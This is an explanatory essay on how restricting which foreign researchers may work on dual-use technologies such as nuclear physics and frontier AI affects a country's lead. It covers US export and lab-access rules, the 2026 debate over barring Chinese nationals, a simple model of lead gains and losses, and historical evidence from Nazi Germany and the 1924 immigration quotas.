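# How restricting who may work on a dual-use technology shapes who leads its development

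## Dual-use technology and the ways states restrict who works on it

In early 1940 Britain kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two Jewish refugee physicists from Austria and Germany, off its secret radar work because they counted as enemy aliens. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021) recounts that they were free to do nuclear physics, which seemed less sensitive. That March they worked out that an atomic bomb was feasible.

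States have long restricted who may work on technologies that matter for war, usually starting with foreigners and recent immigrants. They hope to stay ahead of rivals by letting fewer secrets go abroad. But they lose the work those people would have done, and some of them may go on to do it for a competitor. Exclusion means keeping a group of people, usually everyone of one nationality or origin, out of a project, laboratory, body of knowledge or tool. Screening means deciding access person by person, based on conduct, contacts and the sensitivity of the task. Both fall hardest on émigré researchers, scientists who have left their home country, often under pressure, and work in another.

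A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, as nuclear physics, rocketry, cryptography and advanced AI all do. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS, the EAR also cover purely civilian items, and military items that do not warrant control under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

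### What it means to lead

A country's or organisation's lead is how many months or years sooner it reaches a capability than its nearest rival. Suppose a restriction on who may work on a technology delays the home country by *a* months, because it excludes able people, and delays the rival by *b* months, because less knowledge gets out. The lead then changes by *b* − *a* months. If the home country is delayed by four months and the rival by ten, the lead grows by six months, and it shrinks by six if the delays are reversed. If the excluded people go to work for the rival, they can speed it up, which makes *b* negative.

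A country can lead in knowledge, in working systems or in military use without leading in the others, so who leads depends on which one is counted. In the development of the atomic bomb, Britain was arguably ahead in knowledge in 1940 and 1941. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, describes how the Frisch–Peierls calculation reduced the estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb from tons to kilograms, and how a British government committee concluded by July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, though very costly. The United States then took the lead in working systems when it built the bomb. Its official history called the British contribution "in no sense vital", though Lee notes that few members of the British mission would have agreed. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the first test, which Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, dates to 16 July 1945. The gap between a working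 system and military use is not always so short, and a rival who obtains a design still has to build the factory. A restriction can therefore protect a lead in working systems while damaging a lead in knowledge.

### The instruments

The simplest way for a state to restrict who works on a dual-use technology is to set a citizenship rule for a project or site. Congress included such a rule in the defence authorisation act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025. Since 15 April 2025, the rule has barred citizens and "agents" of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Ambrose (2024) reported for the American Institute of Physics that the bar does not apply to people who are also US citizens or permanent residents. Los Alamos withdrew computer access as well as physical access, according to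 its *NDAA* notice to visiting researchers.

The energy secretary may waive the bar for an individual. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, the secretary must certify to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that admitting the person serves national security and will reveal no classified data. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, said that in practice a waiver "never happens", according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025). A House bill, the *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025*, would extend the bar to all the national laboratories and add Cuba to the list of countries it covers.

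A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, that a person may see secret information. Citizens need one as much as anyone else, and officials decide each case individually. In the United States, officials grade each position by the damage its holder could do and investigate more deeply for higher grades. They then weigh factors such as foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. Having a brother in Shanghai counts as evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it.

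News reports sometimes use "clearance" loosely. The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs* reported that about 3,200 Chinese nationals "received clearance" to work at the Energy Department's 17 laboratories in fiscal 2024. This almost certainly means permission to work there, not a security clearance, since foreign nationals do unclassified research even at the weapons laboratories.

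Most foreign engineers in American companies are more likely to encounter the deemed-export rule. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, the program text that people write and read, but not object code, the compiled version that machines run. The bureau defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee or asylee. Its *Deemed Exports FAQs* list tourists, students, sailors and diplomats among the people the rule covers.

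The employer applies for the licence and the bureau decides. Each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might be passed on. During the review, the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work. Some exceptions allow release to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the arms rules set a standing policy of denying licences for them. Companies manage this through technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may have access to controlled technology, under what conditions and with what checks.

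Consulates and immigration officers enforce visa refusals and entry bans, which can keep out foreigners who have not yet arrived but do not affect people who have already naturalised. China's State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, provides for both. According to The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans*, Article 5 allows the authorities to refuse visas or entry to foreigners on China's sanctions lists, and to ban for one to five years anyone who lies in a visa application. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) reads the article as also allowing officials to stop listed foreigners from leaving.

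Collaboration bans depend on which institutions are involved. Section 238 of the same 2025 defence act, as summarised in Legilist's *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, forbids the Pentagon to fund a university for the specific purpose of doing fundamental research with an academic institution in China, Russia or certain other countries, though an assistant secretary of defence can waive the ban. The rule applies to an American-born professor with a partner in Beijing but not to a Chinese citizen in Ohio whose co-authors are all American. AAU's *FY25 NDAA Research Security Provisions* lists a much broader House proposal, dropped from the final act, to end all Pentagon funding for universities that had agreements with certain entities in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

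Rules on who may work on dual-use technology can affect many collaborations. China's share of American international research collaborations rose from 2–3% in the early 2000s to 20–25% by the early 2020s, according to figures Caroline Wagner of Ohio State University gave Physics Today. Some researchers go further than the rules require. One physics professor, originally from China, told the magazine they refuse to publish with anyone who lists a Chinese affiliation.

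States also use exit controls to restrict their own experts' travel or emigration. Article 4 of Order No. 841 lets China's commerce authorities and other central bodies bar citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules and may thereby endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review notes that the order sets no time limit for these bans. It contrasts the order with American rules, which regulate the transfer of technology but not the movement of people as such.

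Sources disagree about how far China's power to ban people from leaving extends. According to Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), a ban requires a violation and cannot rest on a person's occupation or employer alone. Human Rights Watch says that officials may withhold notice of a ban on security grounds, and that state employers, now including schools and hospitals, increasingly hold their staff's passports. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports, citing unnamed sources, that some AI specialists at private firms already need approval, separate from the order, to go abroad because of the importance of their work.

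### Two engineers and one file

Two engineers at an American company ask to read the same specifications for a piece of equipment. Sending those specifications to China would require a licence. One engineer is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. The other was born in China and is still a Chinese citizen, but has a green card, making them a permanent resident of the United States.

The first engineer would trigger the rule just by reading the file. The University of Oregon's *Export Controls Definitions* counts visual inspection of technical specifications, conversation and supervised practice as forms of release. Because the engineer is a foreign person whose most recent citizenship is Chinese, opening the file would be an export to China. The company has to apply for a licence in the engineer's name and lock the file until it gets an answer.

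The second engineer can read it straight away because permanent residents are not foreign persons, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* page confirms that the regulations do not apply to them. The two engineers have the same passport and country of birth and differ only in immigration status.

Small changes to the story move the line:

- If the first engineer had since become a British citizen, the company would be exporting to Britain. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this answer for an Indian national who naturalises there.
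- If the file fell under the arms rules, British citizenship would help much less. Under ITAR a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explain, and that brings China back in.
- If the project had its own rule limiting it to US citizens, the green card would not be enough. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* guidance warns of such extra restrictions.
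- If the second engineer took the file to Shanghai on a laptop, that would be an ordinary export, and the company would need a licence after all.

### Project, workplace, country, tool

Restrictions can exclude researchers from a project or from a whole workplace. A researcher excluded from a project is still in the country with time to spare, and may do good work for the state elsewhere, as Frisch and Peierls did for Britain. Exclusion from a workplace is harder on people who need equipment. Physics Today reported that in February 2025 around 60 non-US citizens, most of them from China, lost access to the Livermore campus and moved to a building off-site. One physicist among them could still run simulations and analyse data, but some colleagues no longer had the apparatus to continue their experiments.

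A state that bars an expert from the whole country loses all the work they would have done there, and another country can hire them. Exit controls have roughly the opposite effect, since the expert keeps working at home but has fewer contacts abroad.

Barring people from using a tool is the newest form of restriction, and how many people it affects depends on how well the supplier can tell users apart. On 12 June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security told the American AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and began restoring them after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Just Security. People without access to a general-purpose tool also work more slowly on every task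 it would have helped with, including harmless ones.

### Nationality, birthplace, ethnicity and loyalty

Nationality is a legal status that a person can change, unlike place of birth. Ethnicity is distinct from both, and none of the rules above mentions it. Officials usually want to know about a person's loyalty, which no document records.

Restrictions based on citizenship can easily extend to country of birth, allegiance or ethnicity. According to the University of Pittsburgh, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) go by a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, while the State Department office that runs the arms rules also considers country of birth. Where a person's status is unclear, the Bureau of Industry and Security examines family, professional, financial and employment ties, which comes closer to a test of allegiance. Peierls received his British naturalisation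 papers in February 1940, so a test of citizenship alone would have let him join the committee that his memorandum with Otto Frisch had prompted. Yet Reed records that both men were excluded as refugees and served as consultants instead. Ethnicity can also matter without any formal rule. Some faculty members of Chinese origin told Physics Today that they no longer apply for US government grants, and some of them may well be American citizens.

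In a January 2026 letter to the energy secretary, eleven US senators argued explicitly for restrictions based on nationality. According to The Tribune, they said vetting individuals would never be sufficient because Chinese law obliges every citizen to support the country's intelligence work and Beijing intimidates people overseas. They concluded that only a complete ban on Chinese citizens in the national laboratories would be reliable.

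The argument for restricting researchers by citizenship is more about pressure than loyalty, which makes it stronger, because a researcher can detest a government and still have parents living under it. But the argument also applies to Chinese citizens with green cards, who have the same legal obligations and may also have parents in China, and the 2025 act lets them into Los Alamos. Either that exemption is a mistake or officials can learn something about a person from permanent residence that they cannot learn from citizenship.

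## Three views on barring foreign researchers, and where they part

Eleven US senators asked in January 2026 for a ban on Chinese nationals at the national laboratories, and they seem to think the green-card exemption is a mistake. In their letter, which accompanies the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), they complain that the count of about 3,200 Chinese nationals leaves out permanent residents, and they guess that hundreds or thousands more Chinese citizens work there. Some people who worry just as much about Chinese espionage would rather vet researchers than ban them. Others think a ban would mostly help China.

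Nearly everyone in the three camps accepts that many foreign researchers are very good and that China spies on American laboratories, partly by pressuring its citizens abroad. They disagree about how many months of lead the United States gains from those researchers and loses to the spying.

### Exclusion protects the lead

Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Mike Lee, who chairs the energy committee, sent the letter with nine other Republicans. They wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump launched in November 2025 to win the AI race with the help of the 17 national laboratories. China is America's main rival in AI, they wrote, "only because it has stolen American intellectual property". They argued that researchers inside the laboratories are one route for this theft and that the government should close it.

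The senators say individual vetting is inadequate because more Chinese nationals arrive than the Energy Department's counterintelligence office can vet. They add that vetting will tend to miss ties to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) because China hides them, and that the regime can compel even a scientist without such ties to hand over what they have learned.

These reasons are not equally good. A backlog is a reason to hire more vetters or admit fewer visitors. Hidden affiliations are a weakness of background checks, but the senators don't say how often the checks fail. Compulsion is harder to address because investigators look at a person's record, and someone whom nobody has threatened yet has a clean one. Even an accurate check can't prevent someone from being coerced two years later through threats to a parent's job or a brother's passport.

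The senators then go from saying that Beijing can compel scientists to saying that Chinese nationals "will turn everything they know over to the CCP". The second claim doesn't follow from the first and is a much stronger thing to say about 3,200 people. Only the second would make a complete ban the obvious answer.

The Tribune also attributed to the January letter an argument from Chinese law that the published text does not contain. Cotton and Lee made that argument on 23 June 2026, in a second letter released by the Office of Senator Mike Lee (2026). They asked how the Energy Department accounts for China's National Intelligence Law, which they say binds Chinese citizens wherever they live. They also gave newer figures for fiscal 2025, when Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the laboratories, held about 1,300 long-term research assignments and filled about 2,100 jobs. Visits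 and assignments together come to about 3,200, the same total as the year before. If the two counts cover the same things, this fits the senators' complaint that the department had hardly reduced access.

Cotton's Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act would extend the weapons laboratories' bar to all the national laboratories, turning most of the request into law. According to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025), both the Energy Department and the intelligence community would have a say in any waiver. Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science at the department, recommended a similar default ban on Chinese nationals to a Senate committee, the South China Morning Post reported. If waivers are as rare as Siegfried Hecker says they are at the weapons laboratories, a default ban would differ little from a complete one. Democrats on the energy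 committee were blocking the bill in June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mike Lee's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026). A House companion followed on 14 August, according to the Office of Congressman Pat Harrigan's *Congressman Pat Harrigan Introduces GATE Act to Protect U.S. National Laboratories* (2026).

The senators were writing about government laboratories, but the argument that one insider can do enormous damage comes mostly from people who study AI companies, and it depends on the kind of secret involved. Frontier AI labs, which train the most capable models of their time, compete partly on techniques that get better results from the same chips and data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 such techniques halved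 the computing needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain each year, so a rival who obtains a year's worth of techniques gains about as much as it would from tripling its chips.

Techniques are also easy to carry. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that techniques are spread across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads, so no single server holds them all. The experts they consulted rated getting techniques through people, including through careless talk, as highly feasible even for weak adversaries. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Harris and Harris of the AI security firm Gladstone AI interviewed more than 100 specialists. Researchers at the labs generally told them that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten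 minutes.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put the case most strongly in June 2024, in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thought the labs' secrets would be worth as much as a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger, and that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to anyone who brought them. He also expected the leading labs to stay years ahead if they kept their techniques secret, so the United States would lose those years if the techniques leaked. Theft of a trained model can end a lead even faster, because the model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a rival that copies the file erases any lead in training that model.

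Another concern is coercion. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that Beijing typically begins by limiting a relative's healthcare or career, and can then confiscate assets and imprison family members. One former official described a power cut at Berkeley during which Chinese students panicked because they could not make a scheduled check-in. This account comes from one unnamed person, and it is better evidence of how tightly China may watch its students than of how often AI secrets get out this way. Court cases provide firmer evidence, though fewer examples. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google (Mahmood, 2026, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, America First Policy Institute). An older example is Klaus Fuchs, the émigré physicist who gave atomic bomb secrets to the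 Soviet Union.

These writers recommend milder measures than the senators want. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a lab need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and he would vet them, separate them from other projects and watch them closely. Mahmood asks for federal security standards. Harris and Harris say that some of the most capable staff may be compromised and that security therefore means losing talent. They still want the government to find a way to vet and clear the best foreigners, partly by expanding a programme that already helps the national laboratories hire such people.

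### Exclusion gives the lead away

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accept much of the argument about coercion. They describe how a researcher at an American AI company might visit an adversarial country and be pressured to disclose confidential ideas before being allowed to leave. But they reject removing Chinese nationals from the labs. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI, so none of them is a natural opponent of security or American companies.

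They first argue that stopping the most capable states from stealing AI secrets could take years of extreme effort and would deprive the labs of the people who make them strong. Chinese nationals are a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing them in large numbers would send that talent abroad. The companies would then have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site to keep ideas from spreading. The country would give up a great deal, and its secrets would probably leak anyway.

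They also have an objection that does not depend on who is ahead. They think a rival may sabotage an AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and that locking down the labs would create that impression. Someone could accept every number in favour of exclusion and still oppose it for this reason.

Simon (2026) makes a longer-term argument in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute. American universities attract strong students and train them in productive laboratories, and most of the students then stay in the country. Between 85 and 95 per cent of Chinese science and engineering PhD graduates from the early 2000s to the late 2010s were still in the United States five years later, and 83 per cent of the 2017–19 graduates were there in 2023. If the country becomes unwelcoming, Simon argues, they can go to Canada, Britain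 or Australia, which have widened their routes for foreign researchers, or to China, whose new K visa makes it easier for foreigners to start a business or join a research institute.

Simon also thinks restrictions push China to build its own capacity faster and would make Chinese science harder for Americans to follow, since joint work, unlike closed work, tends to lead to publications they can read. The blogger Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion in late summer 2026 that the United States was ahead in models, computing power and revenue, and that pushing out Chinese AI researchers was especially likely to waste that lead. Smith thinks even people who mainly want cooperation on AI safety should care about keeping the lead, because Beijing seems more likely to cooperate when it is clearly behind.

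The strongest figures here measure how much the United States gained from openness. They don't measure how much the same openness sped up China, and a lead depends on both. The retention figures also cover all of science and engineering, most of which nobody proposes to close off. Harris and Harris reply that there is no lead to lose until the labs are secure, because Chinese intelligence may learn of a breakthrough before the American government does. If they are right, every gifted researcher a lab recruits speeds up both countries.

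But Harris and Harris call Chinese labs "genuine contenders, even absent espionage", which contradicts the senators' premise that theft is the only reason China is in the race. A ban that stopped half the theft could be worth a large loss of talent if theft explains nearly all of China's progress, but only a very small loss if it explains a tenth.

### Screen people and tasks

The third view, argued on Just Security after the June 2026 order against two AI models, is that vetting should depend on a person's job. On this view, most employees of a frontier lab never need controlled information, so it is enough to check their immigration status and government lists. People who work with unreleased models, or test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could copy a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would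 face the toughest scrutiny.

It then holds that there is better evidence of risk than a passport. American arms rules already let some foreign companies screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. Defence contractors and chip makers have managed foreign staff for decades, so the labs would be adapting a known procedure. Simon, who favours openness, reaches nearly the same position. He would let nationality count as one factor in assessing a project's risk, never the only one, and would keep the toughest controls for clearly defined sensitive fields.

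Even on this view, some nationality rules remain. According to the article on Just Security, the arms rules may require labs to keep Chinese nationals away from certain weapons-related tests altogether.

The senators' point about compulsion is an objection to screening, and the answer to it is only partly reassuring. A good screener would ask whether a researcher has family in China whom Beijing could use as leverage, whereas a citizenship ban takes no account of family. According to the intelligence professionals Harris and Harris interviewed, Beijing also presses US citizens of Chinese origin, particularly those with family or money in China. The ban would therefore miss a naturalised American with parents in China and exclude a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in Ohio.

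If screeners reject anyone with a mother in China, they will turn away a large share of Chinese-born researchers, and the policy starts to look like a slower way of banning them. Otherwise, they need some other protection, such as limiting how much any one person knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend this as the main principle of defence, and it works against a careless American as well as a coerced Chinese citizen. However, they warn that the measures at the two highest of their five security levels would probably change how an organisation works and reduce its productivity.

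### If money and chips decide the lead

Some of the same writers also give reasons to think that barring foreign researchers matters less than is often assumed. Hendrycks and colleagues call computing power the dominant factor in AI performance. They cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing a model uses and its benchmark scores, and point out that leading companies spend far more on computing than on researchers. Mahmood reports an estimate that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google alone. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described Chinese labs' push for efficiency as largely a matter of necessity. On this view, a country with the chips keeps its lead whichever researchers it admits.

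The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues find it across fifteen orders of magnitude of computing, but two competing labs are usually within one order of magnitude of each other, where a tenfold gain in efficiency from one good idea could decide who is ahead. Labs with the most chips also tend to hire the best people, so the correlation between chips and results partly reflects talent.

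A crude calculation supports the same point. If techniques halve the computing needed every eight months, a fivefold shortage of chips should put a developer about a year and a half behind. Mahmood put the American lead at around seven months in April 2026, even though Chinese chips are spread over dozens of developers, none of which has the full fifth. The comparison is rough because Google uses many of its chips to serve customers. Still, something other than chips has been closing the gap, whether Chinese researchers' own ideas or copying. Hendrycks and colleagues evidently think people matter too, since they want easier immigration for AI scientists.

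The sceptics are right that a lab's speed need not fall in proportion to its staff, though people often assume it does. If chips are the bottleneck, a lab that loses a tenth of its researchers may slow down by much less than a tenth.

### A test

Harris and Harris remark that falling behind China is just as bad whether the cause is theft or burdensome security. That suggests measuring both losses in months of progress.

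Suppose the home country makes *h* months of progress in each calendar month. Its rival makes *r* months through its own work and gains another *l* from leakage. With nobody excluded, the lead grows each month by

*h* − *r* − *l*

Now the home country excludes its foreign researchers and loses a share *s* of its pace, which leaves *h*(1 − *s*). Exclusion stops a share *c* of the leakage, so the rival still gets (1 − *c*)*l*. Some displaced people go to work for the rival and add *d* to its pace. The lead now grows each month by

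*h*(1 − *s*) − *r* − (1 − *c*)*l* − *d*

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the effect of exclusion:

*c* × *l* − *s* × *h* − *d*

So exclusion lengthens the lead only if ***c* × *l* is greater than *s* × *h* + *d***. This is the earlier *b* − *a* worked out month by month, where the home country's delay, *a*, is *s* × *h* and the rival's delay, *b*, is *c* × *l* − *d*.

As an invented example, let *h* be 1 and *s* be 0.1, so that exclusion slows the home pace by a tenth. Let *l* be 0.3, so that the rival gains about nine days of progress each month from leakage, and let *d* be 0.02. The loss from exclusion is then 0.1 + 0.02, or 0.12 months per month.

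- If exclusion stops a fifth of the leakage (*c* = 0.2), the benefit is 0.06. Compared with letting people stay, the lead shrinks by 0.06 months a month.
- If it stops three-fifths (*c* = 0.6), the benefit is 0.18 and the lead grows by 0.06 months a month.

The break-even point is *c* = 0.4. Either way, the difference after a year is 0.72 months, or about three weeks, which is a reason to doubt claims that a staffing rule will decide the race by itself. Larger inputs would give larger differences.

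The rival's own pace, *r*, cancels out, so a strong rival is not in itself a reason for exclusion. Because *c* cannot exceed 1, even a ban that stopped every leak would shorten the lead if total leakage were below 0.12.

| Letter | What it measures | The question it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *h* | The home country's pace | How much of that pace depends on foreign researchers, especially in AI |
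| *s* | The share of pace that exclusion costs | Whether the country can replace the people it shuts out |
| *l* | The rival's gain from leakage | How much knowledge gets out, by every route |
| *c* | The share of leakage that exclusion stops | How much of it travels through the excluded group, and whether screening would stop as much |
| *d* | The rival's gain from displaced people | Whether shut-out researchers build up other countries |

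Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that keeping 90 per cent of the labs' speed beats having everything stolen, which implies an *l* close to 1. With *s* at 0.1 and *d* at zero, security is then worthwhile once it stops more than a tenth of the leakage. Few people would object to that if leakage were so large. But he was defending security measures in general, and a ban by nationality could easily slow the labs by more than 10 per cent and stop less leakage.

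*c* probably deserves more attention than it gets. Some of the best evidence that it is low comes from Mahmood, who fears insiders but also describes how Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic reported more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood thinks distillation explains why Chinese models trail by a steady few months. If he is right, a good deal of *l* comes from copying products, and a lab could dismiss every foreign employee without reducing that part. A staff rule doesn't stop hacking either.

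Exclusion has to do better than screening as well as better than an open door. Suppose screening stops only 30 per cent of the leakage, slows the home pace by 2 per cent and adds 0.005 to the rival's pace. It then lengthens the lead by 0.065 months a month, slightly more than the ban that stops 60 per cent. The senators would say that screening stops almost nothing. If they are right, any ban that passes the break-even point is also better than screening. People who favour screening assume that most of the leakage, *l*, passes through a few sensitive jobs.

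### Delay, sudden losses and morale

The formula assumes that every effect starts immediately and stays constant. But a ban may stop some leakage in its first week, while the damage to research grows slowly as graduate programmes shrink and laboratories lose staff. Simon expects the costs to build up this way.

If *c* stays at 0.6, *l* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.02, while *s* starts at 0.02 in the first year and rises by 0.04 each year after, the ban adds 0.14 months to the lead each month in its first year. The monthly gain then shrinks each year, and the total peaks at nearly four months at the end of the fourth. From the fifth year the ban shortens the lead, and by the end of the eighth the whole gain is gone. Someone who expects the decisive years of AI to come soon, as Aschenbrenner did, could therefore reasonably support a ban that someone planning for the 2040s would reasonably oppose, even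 if they agree on every number.

Leakage may not be steady either. Losing 0.3 months of lead each month adds up to 3.6 months a year. A one-in-ten yearly chance of a theft that shortens the lead by three years produces the same average loss. A government that fears such a theft may be willing to give up more to prevent it than the average suggests.

The effect on morale is harder to measure. A rule may lead researchers it doesn't cover to work less freely or leave, which raises *s* and perhaps *d*. Simon's example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. In a survey he cites, 42 per cent of US scientists of Chinese descent felt the government had racially profiled them. Departures of China-born scientists rose by about 75 per cent after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The pandemic and China's own recruiting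 overlapped with those years, so the rise can't be attributed to the campaign alone.

Strict screening would hurt morale too. Harris and Harris want detailed questions about relatives and travel, continuous monitoring, and reviews of staff members' personal phones and laptops. They concede that this frustrates researchers and slows them down, but suspect many of the best would put up with it because they see the work as a calling. This is a guess, and these researchers have so far been able to choose among several employers that don't ask to review their phones.

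## Whether a country can replace the researchers it shuts out

How much exclusion slows the home country, *s* in the formula, depends on whether anyone else does the missing work. It helps to split *s* into parts:

*s* = *e* × (1 − *m*) + *k*

Here *e* is the share of the country's output that the excluded people produced, and *m* is the fraction of it that others make up. The last term, *k*, is the pace lost because the researchers who remain have fewer good colleagues and teachers. If the excluded people produced a tenth of the output, others make up half of that tenth and the remaining researchers keep their pace, the country slows by 5 per cent. If nobody replaces the excluded people and the remaining researchers' slower work reduces output by another 5 per cent, the country slows by 15 per cent.

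To estimate *m* and *k*, economists look for episodes in which political decisions determined who left or arrived. Comparing places with many and few foreign researchers won't reveal these values, because good researchers move to places that are already doing well. Their estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to many times the excluded people's own work.

### Germany after 1933

In April 1933, about two months after taking power, the Nazi government ordered universities and other state employers to dismiss staff who were "not of Aryan descent". It extended the purge to Austria in 1938. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts, according to *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013).

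Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissal of scientists in Nazi Germany with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing a tenth of the scientists lowered research output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage was long-lasting. Losing a tenth of the buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the universities recovered.

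Universities refilled the posts, but with weaker scientists. Moser and colleagues report that Waldinger's earlier work traced the lasting decline to the quality of later hires. Doctoral students in the affected departments also did worse, but losing colleagues did not make the professors who stayed less productive. So *m* was well below 1 for a long time, and *k* worked mainly through the next generation.

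But Nazi Germany is an extreme case, because the regime drove out many of the best possible replacements along with the people it dismissed, and made the country unattractive to foreigners. A country that bars one nationality can still recruit from everywhere else. The result for buildings may not carry over to today, because many fields now depend on far more expensive equipment than they did in 1940. Waldinger measures the fall in standard deviations, which don't convert into a share of a country's pace, so his figures can't go directly into the formula.

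### The chemists the United States gained

Twenty-six of the dismissed chemists later worked in the United States. If American scientists could have produced the same ideas without them, their arrival should have made little difference to American inventors.

Moser and colleagues tested this using the patent office's classification. They took the 166 technology classes in which at least one German or Austrian academic chemist held a US patent between 1920 and 1970. They then compared the 60 classes in which émigrés to the United States had patents with the 106 in which only other German chemists did, counting patents by American inventors in each class and excluding the émigrés' own.

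Patents by American inventors rose from 149 a year per class before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigrés' classes, and from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. After adjusting for the age of each class, foreign patenting and agreements between firms to pool their patents, Moser and colleagues estimate that the émigrés increased patenting by about 75 patents per class each year, or 31 per cent.

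The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to take off in America, so Moser and colleagues made a second estimate using the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to plan for an American career. This gave an increase of 71 per cent. Moser and colleagues think the first figure is too low because many émigrés got the worse openings. Britain often had first pick, and the chemical company Du Pont turned away the biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish.

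Most of the gain came from people new to the émigrés' fields, many of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working in those fields did not become more productive.

The estimated effect is a lot to credit to 26 professors, only 13 of whom ever held a US patent. Seventy-five extra patents a year in each of 60 classes come to about 4,500 a year, though this counts some patents more than once. Moser and colleagues treat the professors as the visible part of a larger movement, since more junior refugee chemists worked in the same fields. Some of the growth would probably have happened anyway, because the émigrés' classes were about four years younger on average than the others, and the estimates fall most when the calculation allows each class to continue its earlier trend.

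### The quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 Congress capped yearly immigration from each country, and in 1924 it tightened the cap to 2 per cent of the people from that country counted in the 1890 census. Few Eastern and Southern Europeans lived in the United States in 1890, so the rule shut out most immigrants from those regions. Congress wanted to keep out low-skilled workers and exempted professors and students.

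Moser, Parsa and San (2025), in *Immigration and Innovation*, used the birthplaces and careers of 82,094 scientists listed in a directory of American science to study the 1924 immigration law. Until then, scientists from Eastern and Southern Europe arrived in numbers comparable to those from Northern and Western Europe. Afterwards they largely stopped coming, while arrivals from the north and west kept growing. Moser and colleagues estimate that American science lost 1,164 scientists over the next three decades, or about 38 a year. About 670 of them would have come as students, even though the law exempted students.

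To measure the effect on invention, they divided the physical sciences into 646 research fields and identified those in which scientists based in Eastern and Southern Europe had published heavily before the quotas. After 1924, American scientists patented 30 per cent less in these fields relative to the others. Patenting in the two sets of fields had followed similar trends until then. Patenting in the same fields did not decline in Canada, which had no such quotas, so the fields weren't simply becoming less popular.

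Most of the missing patents were ones that American-born scientists would have produced. Moser and colleagues attribute only 1,331 of about 21,700 missing patents to the absent scientists themselves. For each of those 1,331, American-born scientists produced roughly 15 fewer patents. About 18 per cent fewer American-born scientists worked in the affected fields, and those who did patented less. Having fewer collaborators may be part of the reason. Between 1954 and 1963, when the United States refused to readmit the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, Americans made up 24 per cent of his new co-authors, down from 60 per cent before.

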